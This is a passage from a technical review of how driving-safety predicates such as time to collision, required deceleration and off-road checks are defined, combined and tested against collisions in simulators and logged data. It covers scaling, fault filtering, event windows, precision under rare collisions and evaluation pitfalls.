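This calculation compares seconds with metres per second, which makes little sense. Zeng and colleagues divide each margin by a typical scale for its measure, which can change which margin is worse. In the second version of the running example, with a red light 40 m ahead, the lane margin is 0.32 m and the stop-line margin is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 m/s². Without scaling, the lane margin is worse. With scales of 0.5 m and 4 m/s², the margins become 0.64 and 0.30, and the stop-line margin is worse.

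Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a car that crosses the lane line by 20 cm for a tenth of a second gets the same value as one that stays 20 cm over for a minute. It can also stop changing as the violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues measure a car's departure from the drivable area by how much of its footprint lies outside. Once the whole car is outside, that area stays constant however far the car goes, so they add the squared distance to the drivable area.

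### Combining the conditions

The simplest combination counts a run as unsafe if any condition is true. Ferrag and colleagues do this for collisions, red-light crossings and times to collision below 0.5 s. Violations cannot offset one another, but a crash and a slow roll over the line on red receive the same label. False alarms also add up. If three conditions each falsely flag 2% of safe runs, and the errors are independent, the combination falsely flags almost 6%.

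The near-miss threshold does not affect the final label, so a car that comes within 0.6 s of a collision, stops at a red light and later crosses on green is labeled "safe goal". A safe run without a traffic light is labeled "inefficient", because both safe labels require a stop on red.

A weighted sum gives a graded result. Liu ranks scenarios by a weighted sum of five terms: time to collision, minimum distance, lane departure, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and collision. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.2. A car about to hit the vehicle ahead, with 1 for time to collision and 0 for everything else, scores 0.20. A car with 0.3 on four terms and 0 on the fifth scores 0.24 and ranks as more dangerous.

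Liu gives no numbers for the weights and recommends calibrating them with traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. Liu also wants time to collision and distance to dominate in dense traffic, and lane position and comfort to matter more when no conflict is near. Changing the weights this way is sensible for choosing which scenarios to test again, but it means that two scenes with the same score may not be equally risky.

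Ranking the rules prevents small faults from outweighing a serious one. Chang and colleagues use a rulebook, a set of rules in order of priority. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the score, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. If front-gap collapse ranks above stop-line risk, and stop-line risk above lane departure, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a collapse alone scores more than the other two together (3). Each total from 0 to 7 corresponds to exactly one combination of violations, so an analyst can tell from the score which rules were broken. This fails if two rules share a rank.

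The order does not show how serious each violation is, because a car that overruns the stop line by 5 cm counts as much as one that drives straight through. Chang and colleagues therefore keep a separate violation score for each rule. Salah and colleagues similarly argue that the number of exposed road users, the closeness of a collision, its potential severity and the persistence of the danger should be kept separate. Each needs a different response. An imminent collision requires immediate braking, while a danger that persists at a junction may require a change to the signal timing.

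### Adaptive or fixed thresholds

The argument for adapting thresholds is that the same value can indicate different levels of risk in different scenes. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a system that finds conflicts in traffic videos, adjusts its minimum distance to the type of road user, closing speed, angle of approach, crowding and visibility. It uses a fixed time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 s only as supporting evidence. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) go further and learn a measure of collision risk from ordinary driving data, without crash or risk labels.

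Adapting a threshold can also go wrong. *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 s for human drivers and 0.5 s for automated vehicles, because automated vehicles react faster. But faster reactions do not shorten the braking distance. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a time to collision of 0.5 s leaves 5 m, and avoiding contact takes a deceleration of 10 m/s² even if braking starts immediately. The lower threshold would miss dangerous situations and make automated vehicles look safer than human drivers in the same traffic.

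A better threshold also cannot fix a misleading measure. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) points out that time to collision can reach its lowest, most alarming value just before a conflict resolves, then jump to infinity. When a car swerves around an obstacle, for example, the value keeps falling until the paths no longer overlap, even though the driver has nearly escaped by then.

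Fixed thresholds are easier to audit than learned ones. Anyone with the same log can repeat the calculation, and a developer cannot improve a result by retraining the model that sets the limit. A threshold learned from ordinary driving also reflects the habits of the drivers in the data, so if most of them tailgate, tailgating looks normal.

Evidence from human judgments suggests that fixed rules lose little accuracy. In the trajectory comparisons by Chang and colleagues, a random forest trained on such judgments agreed with the human judges 82.3% of the time, compared with 81% for the fixed rulebook. A typical individual judge agreed with the group about 84% of the time. Tuning the rules' parameters raised the rulebook's agreement to only 81.8%. Choosing a separate order of priorities for each scenario raised it to 85–86%, though some of that gain may come from fitting the order to the judgments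 used to score it. In one scene where pedestrians walked close to the car, the default order ranked a lane change higher because it kept more distance, but most people preferred that the car hold its course. These judgments record people's preferences and don't show which driving leads to crashes.

A fixed limit on required deceleration is better for comparing vehicles or software versions because it has the same physical meaning at every speed. A warning system can reasonably adapt its limit to the road surface or the driver's response time. In both cases, the log should store the measures as well as the yes-or-no results. An analyst can then apply a different threshold later, or choose one on part of the data and test it on the rest.

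## Collision and leaving the road as outcomes

A safety predicate is useful only if it predicts an outcome, and a program computes both from the same state data. In that data, a collision is an overlap between two rectangles, and a car has left the road when its rectangle lies partly or wholly outside the mapped road. Both outcomes need exact definitions because the number counted depends heavily on them.

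### Overlapping footprints

In Waymo's simulator Waymax, two objects collide if their footprints overlap at the same time step. For rectangles at an angle to each other, a program can check this with the separating axis theorem, as Pek, Rusinov and colleagues explain in *CommonRoad Drivability Checker*, which presents an open-source toolbox for testing planned paths. The program projects both rectangles onto four directions, the length and width of each. If the projections are separate in at least one direction, the rectangles do not touch. When a rectangle of length L and width W is turned by an angle φ from one of these directions, its projection extends (L/2)·|cos φ| + (W/2)·|sin φ| to each side of its centre.

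Suppose a car the size of the example car cuts in from the left. Its centre is 3 m ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and 2.4 m to the left, and it points 30 degrees to the right of the ego vehicle's heading.

| Direction | Distance between centres | Combined reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ego vehicle | 3.00 m | 4.95 m | Overlap |
| Across the ego vehicle | 2.40 m | 2.97 m | Overlap |
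| Along the other car | 1.40 m | 4.95 m | Overlap |
| Across the other car | 3.58 m | 2.97 m | 0.61 m apart |

The cars do not touch, but a program that checked only the first two directions would report a collision. The 0.61 m gap also serves as a margin. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this signed gap to steer simulated vehicles into conflict with a driving program under test. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) instead measures the distance between boxes with rounded corners.

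Some tests on nuScenes convert each object into grid cells before checking for collisions, and coarse cells produce false collisions. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) found that, with cells 0.5 m wide, about 2% of the paths human drivers had actually taken were counted as collisions. In its example, reducing the cells to 0.1 m removed the false collision.

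### Contacts between two records

Recording data every 0.1 s slightly delays the detection of a rear-end collision. In the earlier braking example, the cars touch at 2.34 s, but the next record is at 2.4 s, when they overlap by 0.88 m.

A collision between crossing cars can be missing from the records entirely. Suppose another car crosses the ego vehicle's path at right angles, and its rear end clears the path 0.05 s after the ego vehicle's bumper arrives. On a real road, the ego vehicle would hit its rear corner. In a simulation without physical contact, the footprints overlap for only 0.05 s, so records 0.1 s apart have an even chance of missing the overlap. Records half a second apart can miss a collision even when both cars arrive together, because at 15 m/s a car 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide occupies the shared area for only (4.8 + 1.9)/15 = 0.45 s. NAVSIM's source data have this half-second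 interval, so Dauner and colleagues interpolate the boxes to 0.1 s before testing for collisions.

Pek and colleagues define a path as collision-free only if it has no contact at any moment, including between records. Their toolbox can replace the footprints at two consecutive steps with one rectangle that encloses both. At 15 m/s with 0.1 s steps, the example car's rectangle grows from 4.8 to 6.3 m long. This can create false collisions. If two cars drive at 15 m/s with 1 m between them, the rear car's enlarged rectangle covers ground that the front car has just left, so the two rectangles overlap.

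A shorter time step reduces both errors. Bi and Wang typically advance their simulation every 10 ms, although their scenarios have steps of 100 ms. Jing and colleagues test for contact every 100 ms but use a diagnostic at 20 ms to flag encounters whose result depends on the sampling interval.

### Filtering by fault

NAVSIM penalises only collisions that it classes as the ego vehicle's fault. There are three cases:

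- the ego vehicle hits a stationary object;
- the front of the ego vehicle hits anything;
- the side of the ego vehicle is involved while it is in a junction or in more than one lane.

One at-fault collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces it to zero. According to *V-Max* (2025), nuPlan uses similar criteria, under which a stopped ego vehicle is never at fault.

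The filter is needed because replayed vehicles cannot brake for the ego vehicle. *AETHER* (2026) measures the effect by running four driving programs twice in the same scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacts. Across 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic lowered the rate of not-at-fault collisions by 0.28 per run. At-fault collisions rose by 0.04, which is within the statistical error. Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles under replay, 98% were rear-end. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of the 200, so sudden braking does not explain most of them. The filter therefore mostly removes artefacts of the replay.

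Counting only at-fault collisions also leaves out some of the ego vehicle's mistakes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving program by letting copies of it drive together, then examined 56 of its failures in Waymax. In 11% of them, the ego vehicle moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. NAVSIM's third at-fault case covers a side impact while the ego vehicle is still across two lanes. None of the cases covers a rear impact, even if the ego vehicle pulled in two metres ahead of a faster car.

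The second case can also lead to blaming the wrong vehicle. If an oncoming vehicle swerves into the ego vehicle's lane and they collide head-on, the contact is at the ego vehicle's front. Sisask and colleagues reported that, of their program's 15 vehicle collisions in CARLA, one was a head-on collision that another vehicle caused this way.

The type of contact is more useful than fault for testing a predicate. Front-gap collapse should predict whether the front of the ego vehicle will hit the lead vehicle, but not whether a follower will hit the ego vehicle. A log should therefore record every contact, with the side of the ego vehicle involved, both vehicles' speeds and the lanes the ego vehicle occupied.

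### Traffic that cannot react

Without a filter, replayed traffic inflates collision counts. In *Apollo World* (2026), 7.7% of runs on an ordinary set of scenes ended in a collision when traffic was replayed, compared with 1.1% when it was reactive.

The error grows with the length of the run. If the ego vehicle drives 1 m/s slower than the human driver did, it is 4 m behind the recorded position after NAVSIM's four seconds. *CCIL* (2023) replays traffic for 25 s, which at the same speed difference is long enough for a vehicle recorded 20 m behind to drive into the ego vehicle. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids the problem by counting only collisions with vehicles in front.

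Reactive traffic has the opposite fault, because it can prevent collisions the ego vehicle would otherwise have caused. Waymo used reinforcement learning to train a driving program among vehicles that brake for whatever is ahead of them. The program collided in 6.5% of runs with this reactive traffic and 25.2% of runs with replayed traffic. A program trained with replayed traffic collided in 4.9% and 8.7% of runs, respectively. According to Waymo, the first program had little incentive to avoid collisions because the other vehicles stopped for it. Running each scene with both kinds of traffic shows which collisions depend on how the other vehicles behave.

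### The edge of the road

A collision check does not detect a car that leaves the road without hitting anything. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that paths that cross the road boundary can have a collision rate of zero on nuScenes, and counts such crossings separately. A car that drifts across a painted lane line into the oncoming lane has not crossed the road edge.

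As with lane departure, definitions of leaving the road differ in which part of the car must be outside. ReactSim-Bench checks only the centre point. NAVSIM counts any corner outside the drivable area, while nuPlan tolerates up to 0.3 m, according to CCIL. Jing and colleagues count the car as off-road whenever more than 1% of its footprint is outside. If the left lane line were also the edge of the road, the example car would meet these conditions at very different times.

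| Condition | Time until met |
|---|---|
| Any corner outside | 0.6 s |
| More than 1% of the footprint outside | 0.8 s |
| A corner more than 0.3 m outside | 1.2 s |
| Centre point outside | 2.6 s |

Checking only the car's centre point misses most brushes with a kerb. In 14% of the failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car turned away from the road edge too sharply and its rear end hit the edge. Checking only the corners can also miss a contact, because a narrow traffic island can lie under the middle of a car while all four corners are on the road. Requiring the whole footprint to stay inside the road covers both cases, provided the checks are frequent enough. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule at only eight moments over four seconds, so it can miss a brief departure.

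CCIL uses a cruder substitute on its second dataset, where a car counts as off-road if it is more than 2 m to the side of the human driver's path. Under this rule, an ordinary lane change would count as leaving the road, but drifting 1 m and hitting the kerb would not.

Jing and colleagues report several definitions side by side. Their figures describe the vehicle that a traffic generator steers towards the ego vehicle, and show whether it behaves plausibly. CrashDojo is their own generator and SAFE-SIM is an earlier one. Each row of the table covers 200 runs with two learned driving programs.

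| Dataset and generator | Centre outside, share of moments | Over 1% of footprint outside, share of moments | Over 1% outside at least once, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, CrashDojo | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| nuPlan, SAFE-SIM | 0.014% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| nuScenes, CrashDojo | 18.0% | 23.7% | 32.0% |
| nuScenes, SAFE-SIM | 21.8% | 30.5% | 39.0% |

For SAFE-SIM on nuPlan, the highest figure is about a thousand times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from whether moments or runs are counted. With CrashDojo on nuPlan, the vehicle was off-road at 156 of 14,000 moments (1.1%) but in 8 of 200 runs (4%), for about two seconds in each of those 8 runs.

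The nuScenes rates are high even for the centre point, and the map is a likely cause. *trajdata* (2023), a common interface to several driving datasets, describes poor nuScenes map coverage away from main roads. Jing and colleagues' figures also include vehicles that started outside the mapped road.

The definition can also change which generator looks better. CrashDojo has the lower rate in every column of the table, but on another off-road measure, which covers a different set of vehicles, its nuPlan rate is 0.045%, higher than SAFE-SIM's 0.002%.

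### Distance to a mapped edge

A road edge in Waymax is a chain of points, each with a direction that puts the road on its left. Applying the formula for the sideways offset d to a point on the car and a nearby edge point therefore gives the signed distance to the edge, positive on the road and negative off it. The smallest value over the car's corners gives a margin in metres. Finding the nearby edge points is slow, and Waymo reports that computing the measures takes longer than moving the vehicles.

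CommonRoad, a set of benchmark scenarios and tools from the Technical University of Munich, has two checks for whether a car has left the road. The first tests whether the car's footprint lies inside the polygons that make up the lanes. The second places thin rectangles along the road edges and tests whether the car hits them. Pek and colleagues timed both checks on 1,000 paths of 20 steps each and found that the first took 87 ms and the second 8 ms.

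The faster check can miss a car that is off the road in two cases. A car that starts outside the road may never touch the boundary, so it would pass. CommonRoad's *Tutorial 03* therefore recommends first checking that the car starts inside. By default, there is also no boundary where a mapped lane ends, so a car can drive off the end of the map without a violation. The tutorial also shows how to widen the boundary, by 1 m in its example, so that a violation becomes a warning that the car is too close to the edge.

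### False outcomes in human logs

Waymo replayed recorded human driving in Waymax and found a collision in 0.61% of scenes and a departure from the road in 0.32%, or roughly 270 and 140 scenes in an evaluation set of about 44,000. Waymo attributes them to noise in the bounding boxes and logs. trajdata also treats overlaps in human logs as a typical sign of box errors, although one of its datasets contains a minor accident. Wrong box sizes or missing map areas cause false departures, but some departures are real because drivers cut corners.

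Waymo calls the human rates a lower bound, but a driving program can fall below them. Sisask and colleagues list a collision rate of 0.43% for Gigaflow, another program trained by driving among copies of itself. A human who passed close to real vehicles can overlap their recorded boxes, while a program can avoid such overlaps by keeping clear of the boxes. At rates this low, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are about as large as the noise in the data.

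Parking lots and driveways cause many of the errors. *Nocturne* (2022), a simulator built on the Waymo data, found that 2% of vehicles started in a collision, mostly where a parked car slightly overlapped its neighbour or the edge of its space. About 3% crossed a supposedly impassable road edge when following their recorded path, because the map left out small gaps in the edge. Sisask and colleagues also found that in 20% of the failures they examined, a vehicle suddenly appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle.

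Dauner and colleagues remove moments at which the human driver scores below 80 out of 100. Before this filter, human drivers scored 99.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 97.0 for staying in the drivable area, and in the filtered training set they scored 100 on both. The failures often came from wrong bounding boxes or an overestimate of the ego vehicle's size, but the filter would also remove a real human error. A more selective rule counts an outcome only when a car goes from separate to touching, or from on the road to off it. This rule excludes vehicles that are in contact at the start, but not vehicles that first appear later already in contact.

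### Runs that end at the first event

Bi and Wang end a simulator run when the human-driven vehicle collides or leaves the road. Other simulations continue after a crash, so one crash can produce several events. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) attributes most timeouts, blocked vehicles and road departures in CARLA tests to earlier collisions. Counting each as a separate outcome would exaggerate the number of failures.

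Stopping at the first event avoids this but leaves any later events unrecorded. Suppose the example car drifts towards the left lane line, which is also the road edge, while the lead vehicle brakes to a stop. If any corner outside counts as leaving the road, the run ends after 0.6 s, before the collision. If only the centre point counts, the run ends with the collision at 2.34 s, just before the centre would have crossed the edge at 2.6 s. A lane-departure warning in that second run would look like a false alarm because the run ended before the departure was recorded. The log should record when and why each run ended, and an analyst should treat later outcomes as unknown rather than absent.

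### Running a red light

Running a red light usually causes neither a collision nor a departure from the road. On one set of CARLA routes, a program trained by Sisask and colleagues broke the red-light rule about a hundred times as often as it hit another vehicle, though most of these violations occurred because CARLA's rule differed from the one used in training. If collisions were the only outcome measured, almost every correct stop-line warning would count as a false alarm.

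Stop-line predicates need an intermediate event, the front bumper crossing the line on red. The predicate can be tested against that event, and the event can be tested against later collisions with crossing traffic. The second test requires crossing traffic in the scene, because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction cannot hit another vehicle.

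## How a predicate is tested against outcomes

The claim that a safety predicate predicts collisions can mean three things. It can mean that the predicate becomes true seconds before a particular collision. It can mean that places or fleets where the predicate is often true have more crashes over the years. Or it can mean that ranking driving programs by how often they trigger the predicate gives the same order as ranking them by collisions. Each claim needs its own test, and a predicate can pass one and fail another. For example, frequent hard braking may mark a dangerous stretch of road, but it is useless as a warning to a driver who is already braking.

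### Matching alarms to collisions

To test whether a predicate warns of a particular collision, an analyst has to decide which records the predicate should be true for. The usual method is an event window, in which the analyst labels every record in, say, the two seconds before a collision as positive and all others as negative.

In the braking example, with records every 0.1 s, the collision first appears at 2.4 s, and a two-second window covers the 20 records from 0.4 to 2.3 s. A time to collision below 1.5 s is true in 12 of them, and front-gap collapse is true in 5. Four numbers then describe each predicate:

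- Recall is the share of positives that the predicate flags. Counted by record, it is 60% for time to collision and 25% for front-gap collapse. Counted by event, both predicates catch the one collision.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the predicate flags.
- Precision is the share of alarms that a collision follows within the window.
- Warning time runs from the first alarm in the window to the collision. It is 1.2 s for time to collision and 0.5 s for front-gap collapse.

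In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) count an event as caught only if an alarm comes strictly before it, so an alarm at the moment of impact does not count. They use only the first event in each run. A missed event counts as zero in the average warning time, so a monitor cannot score well by catching only the easy cases. An average of 0.7 s can mean that the monitor caught every event 0.7 s ahead or half of them 1.4 s ahead, so recall has to be reported alongside it.

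The length of the window also affects the result, because an alarm 2.5 s before a collision counts as correct under a three-second window but false under a two-second one. When Liang and colleagues widened the window from one second to three without retraining their monitor, its event recall on one driving program rose from 0.437 to 0.556 and its average warning time from 0.38 to 0.98 s.

A false-alarm rate per record can be hard to interpret. A rate of 5% means three seconds of alarm in every minute of safe driving, which could be one long alarm or thirty short ones. A developer can better judge how annoying a warning would be by counting separate alarms per hour.

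Some measures, such as post-encroachment time, cannot be tested this way. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and another entering it. Salah and colleagues point out that its observed value is known only when the encounter is over. It can help compare junctions but cannot warn of the encounter it describes.

### Rare collisions and false alarms

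Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs end in a collision, and a predicate flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the safe ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. For at least half of them to be correct, it could flag no more than 90 of the 9,900 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

The table applies the same predicate to 10,000 runs with different numbers of collisions.

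| Runs that end in a collision | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, because collisions are rare, and that drivers dislike false warnings.

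Precision measured on a test set full of staged collisions can overstate precision in ordinary driving, where collisions are rare. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to predict whether a driving program's plan would lead to a collision. In a simulator of staged dangerous scenes, where about half the samples were positive, 95% of alarms were correct when the threshold was set to catch half the collisions. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, at the same recall, between 46.5% and 63.1% were correct, depending on the driving program. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the rarity of collisions may not explain the whole drop.

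The choice of summary score matters when collisions are rare. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random positive record scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This area does not change when collisions become rarer. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore also plots precision against recall, which shows when a measure raises many false alarms in safe traffic. The monitor of Liang and colleagues had an area of 0.833 under the ROC curve and 0.261 under the precision-recall curve on the same records.

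### Alarms that come too late

Every gap measure eventually crosses any threshold before a rear-end collision, because the front gap and the time to collision fall to zero and the required deceleration grows without limit. If every alarm before contact counts as a correct prediction, even a badly chosen threshold has a recall near 100%.

A better test is whether the alarm came while the collision could still be avoided. At closing speed Δv and braking rate b, braking alone cannot prevent contact once the time to collision is below Δv/(2b). With braking of 8 m/s², this limit is 0.63 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 1.25 s at 20 m/s.

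In the braking example, the lead vehicle is also slowing down, which changes how late the ego vehicle can brake. The ego vehicle can still stop behind it if it starts braking at 8 m/s² by 1.40 s, 0.94 s before contact. The table compares the alarm times with that moment.

| Predicate | Becomes true | Before contact | Relative to the last chance to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 3 s | 0.37 s | 1.97 s | 1.03 s before |
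| Required deceleration of 5 m/s², lead braking to a stop | 0.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.56 s before |
| Time to collision below 1.5 s | 1.12 s | 1.22 s | 0.28 s before |
| Time to collision below 1 s | 1.47 s | 0.87 s | 0.06 s after |
| Front-gap collapse | 1.82 s | 0.53 s | 0.41 s after |

All five predicates detect the collision if any alarm before contact counts. Only three raise an alarm while braking can still help, and only the first would leave a driver a full second to respond.

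Yan and colleagues turn this idea into a general baseline. For each moment in a recorded trip, their program searches for a combination of braking, accelerating and steering, within the limits of tyre grip, that avoids the other vehicles. It takes the other vehicles' later paths from the log, so it does not need to predict them. If no such combination exists, the collision is unavoidable, and a good measure should have raised an alarm by then.

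This baseline is lenient in that the search does not require the car to stay on the road, although Yan and colleagues note that such a condition is easy to add. A car that could escape only by driving into a ditch still counts as able to avoid the collision. The search also assumes that the other vehicles would not have reacted to the escape.

Yan and colleagues tested three measures on 5,050 simulated motorway trips of 400 m, 50 of which ended in a crash. The first was ordinary time to collision. The second searches for the ego vehicle's best escape, assuming the other vehicles keep their speed and heading. The third, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, assumes that another vehicle does the worst it can. This worst-case measure had the highest recall but generally the lowest precision, because it raised alarms about vehicles that the ego vehicle was safely overtaking or that were only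 moving into the lane next to it. Time to collision missed crashes in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind. It also missed crashes in which a vehicle cut in from the next lane, because that vehicle was not yet the lead vehicle.

When the alarm had to come 0.5 or 1 s before the unavoidable moment, the area under the ROC curve fell for all three measures. The precision figures would be lower on real roads because the simulated trips contain a crash about every 40 km, far more often than in ordinary traffic.

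A measure may also recognise a collision in progress without predicting it. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) showed a simulated race in which a danger score computed from images rose several steps before the car hit a barrier. The follow-up, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), checked 360 races for a rise in such scores between 0.04 and 1.6 s before contact and found none. The areas under the ROC curve were all below 0.5, so the scores were on average lower before contact than at other times. The time since the start of the race was a better predictor. A related score had, however, reached 0.78 at recognising contact that was already happening. These scores come from images, but a predicate computed from state data needs the same check on many runs, not just one example.

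### Alarms that somebody acts on

In the braking example, a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² from 0.5 s avoids the collision, although the time to collision has fallen below 3 s by then. The danger was real, but the alarm looks false in the log because no collision followed, and this happens more often with better drivers.

Xiong and colleagues made a driving program called UniAD brake to a standstill whenever their monitor predicted a high risk of collision. Its collision rate on staged dangerous scenes fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, so braking prevented a net of about 40 collisions per 100 runs. An analyst with only the logs of the braking runs would see the prevented collisions as alarms without a collision.

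A developer can avoid this by recording the alarms without acting on them, but a human driver or the driving program may still notice the danger and brake. The developer can also simulate the scene again from the moment of the alarm without the ego vehicle's response, but the result then depends on what replaces that response. If both vehicles keep their speed, the test is circular, because time to collision makes the same assumption and so predicts the simulated collision perfectly.

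Yan and colleagues count every alarm on a trip without a crash as false, because they found no objective way to define a near miss. Precision measured this way is best read as a lower limit on how often an alarm points to real danger. This method can also make a measure that detects near misses well look worse than one that doesn't detect them.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

If an analyst tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one, the result partly reflects chance features of those data. For example, Yan and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 s seemed to work best for the worst-case measure on their simulated trips, but it may not be best on other trips.

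The October 2026 study by Liang and colleagues reports results with both kinds of threshold and shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Their monitor, SRP, reads the internal state of a neural network that drives a car, not the state of the scene, so its scores do not show how well a predicate based on positions and speeds would perform. They tested three driving programs on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, using 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for the final test. The events were collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route.

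On a driving program called DriveTransformer, the strongest rival was temporal consistency, which measures how much the program's recent plans and controls change.

| Threshold | Monitor | Event recall | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the test routes | SRP | 0.497 | 0.701 s |
| Chosen on the test routes | Temporal consistency | 0.505 | 0.633 s |
| Fixed on the validation routes | SRP | 0.437 | 0.619 s |
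| Fixed on the validation routes | Temporal consistency | 0.601 | 0.705 s |

With thresholds chosen on the test routes, SRP warned earlier and caught about as many events. With thresholds fixed beforehand, it caught fewer events, had a shorter average warning time, and raised more false alarms (5.2% of negative records against 4.3%). SRP still did better on the other two programs, UniAD and VAD.

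The size of the reversal is uncertain. Each test route contributes at most one event, so the gap between 0.437 and 0.601 is at most about seven events. The figures are also hard to reconcile. SRP's false-alarm rate rose above the 5% allowed in the first comparison while its recall fell, but loosening the threshold on the same scores cannot lower recall. Averaging over several runs could produce this pattern.

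A competing method should also get the same training as the new method. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the temporal-consistency features, its event recall on DriveTransformer was 0.528, above SRP's 0.497, with thresholds chosen on the test routes.

Predicates with thresholds from regulations, such as the 5 m/s² limit, largely avoid the problem of fitting a threshold to the test data. If a threshold needs fitting, the analyst should fit it on separate runs and then report the false-alarm rate on the test runs. That rate will usually differ from the target, and in the study by Liang and colleagues it ranged from 2.4% to 6.8%.

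### Test scenes that come from the training set

A driving program may perform well on scenes used in its training and worse on new ones. Developers therefore test it on held-back scenes, but these can overlap with the training scenes without anyone noticing.

MetaDrive builds each scene from a number called a seed, which it gets by dividing the requested seed by the size of the scene pool and taking the remainder. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, published in June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported that with the default pool of 100 scenes, their supposedly new test seeds 10000 to 10019 gave scenes 0 to 19, which were in the training set. They enlarged the pool to 10,000 and described the test scenes as unseen. But dividing those seeds by 10,000 also leaves remainders of 0 to 19, so they still gave the same scenes.

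Tetteh and Fleming corrected this in the September follow-up, which describes all their MetaDrive results as performance on the training pool. They had not recorded which scenes the training runs used, so the size of the overlap is unknown. Their main result on MetaDrive's medium level also disappeared. In June, their method had cut the share of runs with very high collision costs from 41% to 26%. Under the new procedure, the share was 26% without the method and 28% with it. The overlap cannot explain this change, because both evaluations drew on the training pool. The evaluations differed in the trained programs, the number of runs and the handling of traffic, which MetaDrive varies at random even when the seed stays the same.

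A log should store the identity of the scene that the simulator loaded as well as the requested seed. A predicate with fixed thresholds does not learn from training scenes, but the driving program does. If the test includes those scenes and the program crashes less often on them, the test contains fewer collisions, and the precision of every predicate falls. In data recorded on real roads, records from one drive resemble each other, so an analyst should put the whole drive into either the training set or the test set.

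### Comparing places and fleets

A predicate whose alarms are right only 15% of the time can still identify dangerous places if that rate is about the same everywhere. Alarms are also much more common than crashes, so an analyst can compare two junctions after days instead of years.

The comparison should use alarms and crashes per vehicle, because busier places tend to have more of both. Suppose one junction has 20,000 vehicles a day, 40 alarms a day and 4 crashes a year, and another has 5,000 vehicles a day, 20 alarms a day and 1 crash a year. The two junctions have the same crash rate per vehicle, but the quieter one has twice as many alarms per vehicle. Comparing raw counts would make the test look successful, because the busier junction has more alarms and more crashes.

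*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compares rates of hard braking, taken from vehicle speeds and smartphone sensors, with police-reported crash rates on road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking tended to have higher crash rates, even after adjustment for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. Hard braking is often a driver's response to danger, so it can indicate a risky road segment even though such reactions confuse a test of single collisions.

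The US Federal Highway Administration's Surrogate Safety Assessment Model computes conflicts from simulated vehicle paths, using time to collision and post-encroachment time. According to *PRISA* (2026), later studies found that its results correlate significantly with recorded crashes at junctions with traffic lights.

Neither result shows that a particular alarm precedes a particular crash. Using alarm counts to compare fleets is also riskier than using them to compare places. If one fleet's drivers brake sooner after each alarm, that fleet has fewer crashes for the same number of alarms, so ranking fleets by alarms can put them in the wrong order.

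### Ranking driving programs

The remaining test scores a group of driving programs using little computation, then checks whether the scores agree with results from longer, interactive simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025) did this with 83 programs, 37 based on rules and 46 learned from data. It compared the two-stage NAVSIM score with results from nuPlan's simulator, where each program drives for eight seconds among vehicles that react to it. The correlation was r = 0.89, so the two-stage score accounts for about 80% of the variation in the simulator's results (R² = 0.8). A single-stage score, which leaves out the second stage's synthetic starting positions, reached r = 0.83 (R² = 0.7). The two-stage test calls the driving program 13 times per scene on average, compared with 80 times in the simulator.

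These figures do not isolate the value of alarms, because the score combines a time-to-collision check with collisions, departures from the road, comfort and progress along the route. The programs ranged from simple rules, such as holding a constant speed, to strong planners, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with driving on real roads.

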